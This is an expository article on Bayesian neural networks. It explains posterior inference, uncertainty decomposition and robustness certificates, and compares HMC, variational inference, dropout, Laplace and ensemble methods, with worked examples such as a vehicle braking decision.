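# Bayesian neural networks, calibrated uncertainty and the certification of safety-critical decisions

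## Weights, predictions and certificates: the basic ideas

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. An ordinary network gives one answer for each input. A BNN combines the answers of many networks, all of them more or less compatible with the training data, and the spread among those answers is a measure of how far the data settle the matter. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and part of its appeal now lies in applications where a wrong output can injure someone, such as driving, medical diagnosis and collision avoidance in aircraft. (The same abbreviation also stands for binarized neural networks, a different subject.)

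Before a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is trusted with a decision that can harm people, its users must decide which uncertainties matter and what to prove about them. The training data may be consistent with several quite different networks. The scene may be too unclear for even the right network to be sure. Tampering or an unlucky glare may also cause a network that is right about nearly every image to misclassify this one. A proof about one of these problems does not cover the others. For example, a network's prediction can be provably stable under small changes to an image and still be wrong, and a BNN whose stated uncertainty is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on an altered one.

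### One network, many weight settings

A neural network is a function $f^w$ that turns an input vector $x$, for instance the pixels of a camera image, into an output vector. The vector $w$ holds all its weights and biases and fixes which function it is. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds the biases and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to compute by hand, in which $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers by zero:

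$$z_1=\sigma(x_1+x_2),\quad z_2=\sigma(x_1-x_2)$$
$$z_3=\sigma(z_1+3z_2),\quad z_4=\sigma(-z_1+2z_2)$$
$$y_1=z_3,\quad y_2=-2z_3-z_4$$

For the input (1, 0), the outputs are 4 and −9. Changing a single weight, the 3 in the second line, to 2 makes the outputs 3 and −7.

In classification, the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 4 and −9 give the first class a probability above 0.99999. That probability describes only one setting of the weights, and it would be the same whether that setting was learned from three training examples or a million. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that if a model is 95% confident in a wrong class, nobody may think to question it, whereas a high stated uncertainty lets a person step in before the decision.

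The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data come in. Then comes a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ pairs, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. The likelihood measures how well a given weight setting accounts for them:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

Each factor is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed output $y_i$. For classification, this probability usually comes from the softmax, and for regression, from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the network's output. Multiplying the factors assumes that the examples are independent given the weights.

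Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their effect:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is the numerator summed (strictly, integrated) over every possible $w$. It is the same for all weight settings and makes the posterior add up to one. Ordinary training searches for a single $w$ that fits well and throws the rest away. A BNN keeps the rest, and for a new input $x^*$ it averages over them:

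$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

The posterior predictive is the distribution over the unknown output $y^*$, found by averaging the network's predictions over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with either sampled weight settings or a simple distribution of similar shape.

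In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) put error bars on the weights and outputs of neural networks. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, he argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior, which "moderates" the output of the most probable network and improved performance in his tests. In his Toronto thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) named two difficulties that remain today: a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what people already know about a problem, and integrating over the posterior takes a great deal of computation.

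### Choosing an action

A probability is not yet a decision. For that one needs a loss $L(a,y^*)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the truth turns out to be $y^*$. The Bayes decision is the action with the lowest expected cost under the posterior predictive:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\min_{a}\int L(a,y^*)\,p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})\,dy^*$$

In a simple example, a vehicle must either continue or stop, and the posterior leaves only three weight settings, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (Equal priors and likelihoods in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 would produce these values.) The networks with these weights give different probabilities of an obstacle for the current camera image. The loss is 1 for a needless stop, 20 for a collision and 0 for the right action.

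| Weight setting | Posterior probability | Obstacle probability | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 |
| Posterior average | 1.0 | 0.145 | 2.90 | 0.855 |

An engineer who kept only the most probable network, A, would let the vehicle continue, because the expected loss is 0.40 for continuing and 0.98 for stopping. Averaging over the three networks gives an obstacle probability of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.145. The expected loss is then 20 × 0.145 = 2.90 for continuing and 0.855 for stopping, so the Bayes decision is to stop.

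Most of the 0.145 comes from C, the least probable of the three networks, which contributes 0.12. Continuing has the lower expected loss only while $20p<1-p$, so the obstacle probability $p$ must be below 1/21, or about 0.048. If A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3, C needs a posterior probability of only about 0.03 to raise the average above this threshold. An approximate posterior that captures A and B well but misses C would then have 97% or more of the posterior right, and can still lead to the wrong decision.

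The choice of loss matters just as much. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard losses. For classification it uses the 0–1 loss, which penalises every wrong answer equally, so the Bayes decision is the class with the highest averaged probability. For regression it uses a loss that penalises distance from the true value and makes the average output the best decision. Under the 0–1 loss the road above counts as clear, since "no obstacle" has probability 0.855. Proving that the most probable class never changes would therefore not prove that the vehicle brakes when it should. To prove that, the property has to include the actual losses from each kind of error, and the proof has to address the threshold of 1/21.

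### Ignorance and noise

The same averaged probability can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, and in a BNN it appears as differences between the predictions of weight settings that fit the data. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain under the model even if one knew the right weights, such as uncertainty from sensor noise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

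Suppose the vehicle later meets three scenes much like the one above, with the same obstacle probabilities from each network, and the road turns out to be clear each time. Network C gave only a 0.40 chance of a clear road in each scene, so Bayes' rule cuts its posterior probability from 0.2 to about 0.017. With less weight on C, the disagreement shrinks and the averaged obstacle probability for the next such scene falls to 0.040. This is below the threshold, so continuing now has the lower expected cost. If A, B and C had instead all given an obstacle probability of 0.145 from the start, the original decision and its expected costs would have been the same. But with no disagreement between the networks, the three clear roads would have been equally likely under each of them, so the posterior would not have changed and the vehicle would keep stopping at such scenes.

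Many definitions equate epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty. Writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller. Most people treat a coin toss as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the face better than chance, so the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise regard the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

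Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict even within one fixed model. *Position* (2025), a critique of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" with a focus on language-model agents, considers a learner with only two candidate models left, each placing all its probability on a different value. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between candidates, but close to zero if it means how many candidates remain, because the data have already ruled out nearly all the others.

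*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that more data of the same kind may not reduce disagreement at all. In its construction, a hidden binary fact determines the answer, and ordinary data carries no information about that fact. The disagreement stays as large as that over a fair coin however much ordinary data arrives, but one observation of a different kind removes it entirely. Similarly, if two driving networks differ only on snow, more summer driving will never distinguish them, while a single winter recording might. So whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect, as well as on the uncertainty itself.

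*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to researchers using the same two terms for several things, including a model's uncertainty about a prediction, its predictive performance and the scatter in the data. For a BNN, the most useful reading of epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among models sampled from the posterior, because anyone with those samples can compute it. However, disagreement doesn't guarantee that more of the same training data will reduce the uncertainty.

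### Worst-case inputs and what a certificate is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green changes the classification of a traffic light from red to green. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, but some modern cars have misread real signs, and they also show a physical attack in which someone altered the digit 3 on a sign. Averaging over weights does not by itself protect against such attacks, because the posterior describes uncertainty about the network, not how an attacker picks the image.

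The usual defence starts by drawing a boundary around the changes to consider. For an ordinary classifier with one set of weights, Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness at an input $x$ with correct class $y$ as

$$\forall x'\in\mathbb{B}_p(x,\epsilon):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x')=y$$

Here $\mathbb{B}_p(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of all inputs within $\ell_p$ distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. With the $\ell_\infty$ distance, every pixel may change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. An input in this set whose predicted class differs from $y$ is an adversarial example. The condition covers every $x'$ in the set, so testing a million altered images without finding a failure does not prove that it holds.

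A specification generalises this to a set of inputs, $T$, and a set of outputs that count as safe, $S$. Wicker and colleagues let $T$ be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and describe $S$ by linear inequalities on the outputs. One inequality might require the score for "obstacle" to exceed the score for "clear". The same format can express other requirements, including individual fairness (similar people get similar outputs).

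A certificate is a proved statement, usually a bound, about how a given model behaves on a specification. For a BNN, the statement must cover the posterior as well as all of $T$. It may concern the posterior probability that a network is safe, or the decision based on the networks' averaged predictions. For the vehicle, a useful certificate would prove that the averaged obstacle probability stays above 1/21 for every image in $T$, so that the system would still stop under any permitted alteration.

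Wicker and colleagues study a BNN that distinguishes speed-limit signs from warning signs. They take a photograph of a 50 km/h sign and consider all images within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 2/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They prove that the averaged probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for every image in that set, so the set contains no adversarial examples. They also consider a set of images around a nonsense sign, which the model should be uncertain about, and prove that neither class reaches a probability of 0.75, their chosen threshold for confidence, anywhere in that set.

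These bounds are sound, meaning that they are never wrong for the stated model, but they may be loose. The true minimum for the speed-limit sign could be 0.81 or 0.95. A verification method that relies on loose bounds can end without either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Sound bounds also cannot establish calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The 0.81 is a probability computed from an approximate posterior, and signs given such a probability may not be speed-limit signs about that often.

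A mathematical certificate is different from regulatory approval, although "certified" in everyday use suggests that an authority has signed something. Regulatory approval is an authority's decision, based on a whole body of evidence, that a product may go into use, and a certificate is at most one item of that evidence. A correct proof about the sign classifier would still hold if the car had faulty brakes, but no authority should allow that car on the road. Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that safety assurance for AI needs regulated processes and clear accountability, and they offer proofs as tools for use within those processes. They recommend them mainly for safety- or security-critical settings because such proofs require a lot of computation.

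## How a distribution over weights is computed

Two weight settings are easy to compare because the posterior probability of each is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the training data. Averaging over all settings is much harder because it requires the denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(\mathcal{D})$, called the evidence. A network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so in general the integral for $p(\mathcal{D})$ has no closed formula. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying every combination of just ten values per weight in a network with 83 weights would take $10^{83}$ passes through the training data. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the subject, divides the methods for handling this problem into sampling and optimisation.

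### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight settings from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape. The height of the landscape at $w$ is

$$U(w)=-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)-\log p(w)$$

so probable weight settings lie low. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight from a Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one needs the gradient of $U$ over the entire training set.
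3. Compare the total energy, height plus kinetic energy, with its value at the start. If it has risen by $\Delta H$, move to the new position with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$ and otherwise stay put. If it has not risen, always move.

The third step corrects for the errors that finite steps introduce. The unknown evidence would only add a constant to $U$, so the calculation omits it. HMC needs a prior, a likelihood and their gradients, and it outputs a list of weight settings. Averaging the predictions of those settings approximates the posterior predictive.

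HMC is exact only in the limit of an endless run. A finite chain can miss a region, as might happen with network C in the braking example, and the stated uncertainty is then too small. HMC also takes a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to see what the posterior of a modern network looks like. Their main image experiment used a 20-layer classifier, ResNet-20, and 40,960 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each new weight setting took 70,248 leapfrog steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 settings of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. The run used as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, which normally takes a few hundred.

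Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one to check whether the chains had explored the same regions. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed the usual threshold. Some individual weights failed badly, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space while making similar predictions. They concluded that one long chain represents the predictions nearly as well as several. Later researchers were less optimistic. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) write in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that even the No-U-Turn Sampler, the self-tuning version of HMC, cannot sufficiently explore the many separate peaks of such posteriors. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters in *Attacking Bayes*.

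### Variational inference with independent Gaussians

Variational inference (VI) chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. The most common family gives every weight its own independent Gaussian:

$$q(w)=\prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)-\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})]$. The evidence appears in it only as a constant. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising an objective that anyone can estimate:

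$$\mathcal{F}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w))$$

The first term is high when typical draws from $q$ fit the data, and the second pulls $q$ towards the prior. In each training step the computer draws a random number $\varepsilon_j$ for each weight and sets $w_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$. It then computes the loss on a mini-batch, a small random part of the training data, and adjusts $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by gradient descent. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, learning both a mean and a standard deviation for each weight doubles the number of learnable parameters, and each prediction still requires several sampled networks.

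A network with two weights and output $f(x)=|w_1+w_2x|$ is enough to show what goes wrong. The data are two measurements, $y=1$ at $x=1$ and $y=1$ at $x=3$, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The constant function 1, with weights (1, 0), and the V-shaped function $|x-2|$, with weights (−2, 1), both pass exactly through the two points. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves each function unchanged. The posterior puts nearly equal probability on the two functions.

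Around (1, 0) the two weights have a correlation of −0.89, because $w_2$ must fall when $w_1$ rises to keep the line near both points. The posterior there is a narrow diagonal ridge in weight space. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this correlation, and the KL divergence heavily penalises any $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The best fit therefore shrinks to lie inside the ridge, which reduces the standard deviation of $w_1$ from 0.16 to 0.07 and that of $w_2$ from 0.07 to 0.03. The same penalty keeps the fit at one of the two solutions, since a Gaussian wide enough to cover both would put most of its probability in the empty space between them.

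The last three columns give the standard deviation of the network's output, without measurement noise:

| Input $x$ | Constant solution | V-shaped solution | True posterior | One correlated Gaussian at (1, 0) | Independent Gaussians at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (beyond the data) | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 (between the data) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 5 (beyond the data) | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

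At $x=-1$ the independent Gaussians give less than a tenth of the true spread. At $x=2$, ignoring the correlation instead widens the spread slightly, from 0.07 to 0.09, and the error there comes from missing the V. Real posteriors seem to have a similar geometry. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted a slice of weight space through three samples from a single HMC chain, the samples lay in three apparently separate peaks, and they expect single-Gaussian methods to miss many good solutions. A certificate computed from such a Gaussian applies only to that Gaussian, which may be far from the true posterior.

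### Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation

Two methods that need less computation start from ordinary training. Dropout is a training technique that sets each unit's output to zero with some probability $r$, such as 0.1, at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues this random zeroing at prediction time. Each pass through the network then gives a slightly different answer, and the user averages several dozen passes. Feng and colleagues class the method as a form of variational inference (VI) with a particularly simple family of distributions. Training requires no extra computation if the network already uses dropout, and prediction requires one pass per sample.

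The crude family is the price. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from the last layer's units, with the survivors scaled up by $1/(1-r)$ to keep the average right. Dropout in that layer gives the output a variance of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2$$

The number of training examples does not appear, so if ten times as much data leaves the contributions unchanged, the stated uncertainty stays the same, although the posterior should have narrowed. An engineer has to retune $r$ to narrow the stated uncertainty.

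The Laplace approximation, which MacKay already used in 1992, begins with one trained network, the weight setting $\hat{w}$ with the highest posterior density. It then fits a Gaussian to the shape of the peak:

$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}(\hat{w},H^{-1}),\qquad H=\nabla^2U(\hat{w})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of $U$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where $U$ curves steeply. This method gives the "one correlated Gaussian" column when applied to the constant solution in the two-weight example. It captures the tilt of the ridge but misses the V.

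For a network with 11.2 million weights, $H$ has about $1.25\times10^{14}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Practical versions either approximate $H$ layer by layer with products of smaller matrices or treat only the last layer as uncertain. A last layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs has 5,120 weights, and its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. Gillis and Trappenberg regard the last-layer versions as the most practical, partly because one can add them to a trained network without retraining it. They also say that Bayesian last layers correct the extreme confidence common networks show far from the training data. But everything before the last layer is fixed, so two road scenes that produce the same inputs to that layer get the same stated uncertainty, however different the images are.

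### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. With $K$ members, training and prediction each take $K$ times as much computation as for one network. In the two-weight example, if each run were equally likely to end at the constant or the V, five runs would find both functions with probability 15/16. Each run would return only a single point, so the ensemble can capture separate peaks but not their width, whereas a Laplace approximation captures the width of one peak and misses the others.

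Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. The procedure does not weight members by their posterior probability. If training found the three networks of the braking example equally often, the averaged obstacle probability would be 0.223, whereas the posterior gives 0.145. Adding members would not help, because the average converges to whatever the training procedure tends to produce. Disagreement between members may also reflect that procedure as much as the data. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore put deep ensembles in a separate family, but rate them the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty.

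Izmailov and colleagues disagreed, based on measurements of how closely methods that need less computation reproduce the predictions of their HMC runs. "Agreement" is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same top class as HMC. "Total variation" is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images, so lower values mean a closer match. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The last column gives accuracy on test images that they corrupted, for example with noise.

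| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| VI, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling with mini-batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| The same with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

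(The Langevin methods in the last two rows add random noise to ordinary gradient steps, so that the weights wander around the posterior instead of settling at one point. They use mini-batches and skip HMC's accept-or-reject step, which makes them far cheaper and slightly wrong.)

Ensembles come closer to HMC than VI does, although VI is the method formally classed as Bayesian. According to the study's text, ensembles also beat two of the mini-batch samplers on total variation, but its figures show the samplers slightly ahead. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable approximation to the posterior predictive, at least for this network, and the label "non-Bayesian" is a poor reason to prefer VI.

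The last column gives reason to doubt that a better posterior is a safer one. HMC approximates the posterior more faithfully than any other method in the table, but it has the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, about eight points below the simplest Langevin sampler. Izmailov and colleagues call this result surprising.

### The cold-posterior dispute

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had asked whether the exact posterior is worth approximating at all. They noted that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a BNN, and they tested what happens when one sharpens the posterior with a temperature $T$:

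$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has $T<1$ and counts the evidence more than once. Setting $T=0.01$ has the same effect as repeating each training example 100 times and sharpening the prior. If the posterior is Gaussian, its standard deviations shrink to a tenth of their values at $T=1$.

Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a mini-batch Langevin sampler for 1,500 epochs and averaged 27 sampled networks. At temperature $T=1$ the average predicted worse than one ordinarily trained network. Below $T=0.1$ both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities improved markedly, and the average still beat the single network at $T=0.0001$. On a second task, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier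 researchers had also cooled their posteriors, some by accident. In variational inference they usually did this by multiplying the KL term by a factor below one, which ranged from 1/2 to 0.00001 in the papers that Wenzel and colleagues list.

They then tried to explain the effect. Inaccurate sampling seemed an unlikely cause, since their sampler agreed with HMC on small networks with synthetic data, and changing the mini-batch size made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause. Networks drawn at random from it assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an unreasonable assumption to make before seeing the data. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and they did not determine the cause.

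Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared. With their own HMC sampler, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy on the film reviews too. Augmentation cannot explain why the two studies differ on that task, because Wenzel and colleagues had not used any there. The studies used different samplers and different prior variances (1/40 and 1).

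Later papers found no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold-posterior effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. (Curation means leaving ambiguous examples out of the dataset, which makes the remaining labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes.) *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reviewed the explanations and noted that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives the most general answer so far. It includes a proof by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa that the effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less closely than it should. A wrong prior or likelihood therefore causes the effect only if it leads to underfitting, and lowering the temperature $T$ is then a reasonable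 fix. Changing $T$ widens or narrows a BNN's uncertainties, so anyone who reports them should also report $T$.

### Sampling networks with millions of weights

The newest samplers combine ensembles with faster dynamics. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues first train a deep ensemble and then start a short chain from each member, so that the chains cover different peaks and also sample the area around each one, which the ensemble alone misses. Their chains use microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which a particle changes direction but keeps a constant speed. They drop HMC's accept-or-reject step because it requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows. Instead, they monitor the total energy, which a perfect simulation would conserve, and shrink the steps if it drifts too much. The method's predictions matched or improved on those of ensembles that used the No-U-Turn Sampler, and it ran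 up to ten times faster. It still needed the gradient over the full dataset at every step.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, removed that requirement. Mini-batch gradients are noisy, and the noise can replace the random kicks that such a sampler needs. But the noise is stronger for some weights than for others, and they prove that this pushes the samples away from the true posterior. To correct this, they rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. They also reject any step with an unusually large energy error, because without this check the sampler failed even on a network with 428,000 weights. Using both mechanisms, they sampled a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a small language model with 10.8 million and an image transformer with 22 million.

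On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18 reached 91.4% accuracy, against 90.0% for a plain deep ensemble. An older sampler with cyclical step sizes also reached 91.4%. These predictive gains do not show that the samples follow the posterior. On one ten-dimensional test distribution with known moments, the rescaling cut the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, while the full-data version reached 0.0001. Sommer, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains and say that all mini-batch samplers share the problem. These samplers are also often sensitive to the size of the mini-batch. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way of adding the noise to address this.

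### Variational optimisers and low-rank adapters

VI has been scaled to larger networks than sampling has. For years it had a reputation for working poorly on large networks, which *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) attributes to people maximising its objective with standard optimisers that suit it badly. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) introduced IVON, an optimiser designed for VI. They used it to train from scratch both ResNets and GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has over 100 million weights. They report that IVON matched or outperformed Adam, the usual optimiser, and gave better predictive uncertainty with almost the same amount of computation.

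IVON keeps the independent Gaussians but gets their variances from the curvature of the loss, as the Laplace approximation does. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h_j+\delta)}$$

Here $h_j$ is the estimated curvature for weight $j$, $\delta$ is a constant that comes from the prior, and $\lambda$ is the "effective sample size", which the user sets. At each step IVON draws one random weight setting and computes an ordinary mini-batch gradient there. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), it can estimate the curvature from that same gradient with a single extra vector multiplication, which keeps the computation low. If $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples, the objective is the standard VI objective. A larger $\lambda$ counts the data more than once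 and makes the posterior cold.

Researchers have since applied IVON to answering questions about audio recordings, in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), and to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026). IVON is not always stable. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, IVON broke down on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with just 83 weights, even after a search over 160 settings. When it did run, its best setting fitted the training data better than the rival method. None of these results measures how far IVON's approximation is from the true posterior. A Gaussian with independent weights has the same limitations at 100 million weights as at two.

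For still larger language models, usually only a small added part is Bayesian. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained model and learns a correction to each of several weight matrices, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 48,000. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* replaces the usual optimiser with IVON during this step, so the entries of the thin matrices get Gaussian distributions and everything else stays fixed. Its tests used Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, on commonsense reasoning questions. This model is far larger than any network HMC has been used on, but nearly all of its weights have single values. The resulting uncertainty covers what the model learned from the fine-tuning data but not errors from its original training.

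## Separating ignorance from noise in a prediction

Averaging the networks' predictions hides why the model is unsure, whatever method approximates the posterior. In the braking example, an averaged obstacle probability of 0.145 makes the vehicle stop whether or not the three networks disagree, but the engineers would need to fix a different problem in each case.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, illustrate the difference with two photographs. One shows an unfamiliar object in plain view. A person may recognise it, so the system should ask one. In the other, something blocks the view of the object. A person can't see it either, and the remedy is to take a new picture. For a vehicle, ignorance about a kind of scene calls for more data on such scenes, and for caution until the data arrive. Noise calls for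 wider safety margins, such as a lower speed, or for better sensors.

### Entropy for classes, variance for numbers

The standard split for classification uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1. With two classes it is largest when both have probability 0.5, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. (With natural logarithms the unit is called the nat.) The entropy of the posterior predictive is the total uncertainty, and it divides exactly into two parts:

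$$\underbrace{H[p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\,H[p(y^*\mid x^*,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y^*;w\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part is the mutual information between output and weights, which is how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the output, on average. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

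In the braking example, the predictions of networks A, B and C have entropies of 0.098, 0.199 and 0.673 nats. Their average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.243, which is the aleatoric part. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.414. The difference, 0.171, is the epistemic part, about 41% of the total. If all three networks had given a probability of 0.145, the total would still be 0.414, but all of it would be aleatoric.

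This split does not fully separate ignorance from noise, because the aleatoric part is an average over networks that may be wrong and so changes as the posterior changes. After the three clear roads described earlier, the epistemic part falls to 0.026, as it should. The aleatoric part also falls, from 0.243 to 0.143, although neither the scenes nor the camera changed. More than half of the original 0.243 came from network C, whose prediction was close to 0.5, and the data have since nearly ruled C out.

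For regression, the law of total variance gives a similar split:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}[\sigma_w^2(x^*)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}[f^w(x^*)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here the network has two outputs, a predicted value $f^w$ and a noise variance $\sigma_w^2$. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, describes the calculation for Monte Carlo dropout. The network runs several times on the same input. The average of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted values estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

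A poor approximate posterior can make ignorance look like noise. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the measurement noise has a variance of 0.01. At $x=-1$, beyond the data, the true posterior gives the output a variance of about 1, so ignorance accounts for 99% of the total variance. The independent Gaussians give the output a variance of only about 0.006. An engineer who relied on them would attribute about 60% of a much smaller total to noise, and might buy a better sensor when more data was needed.

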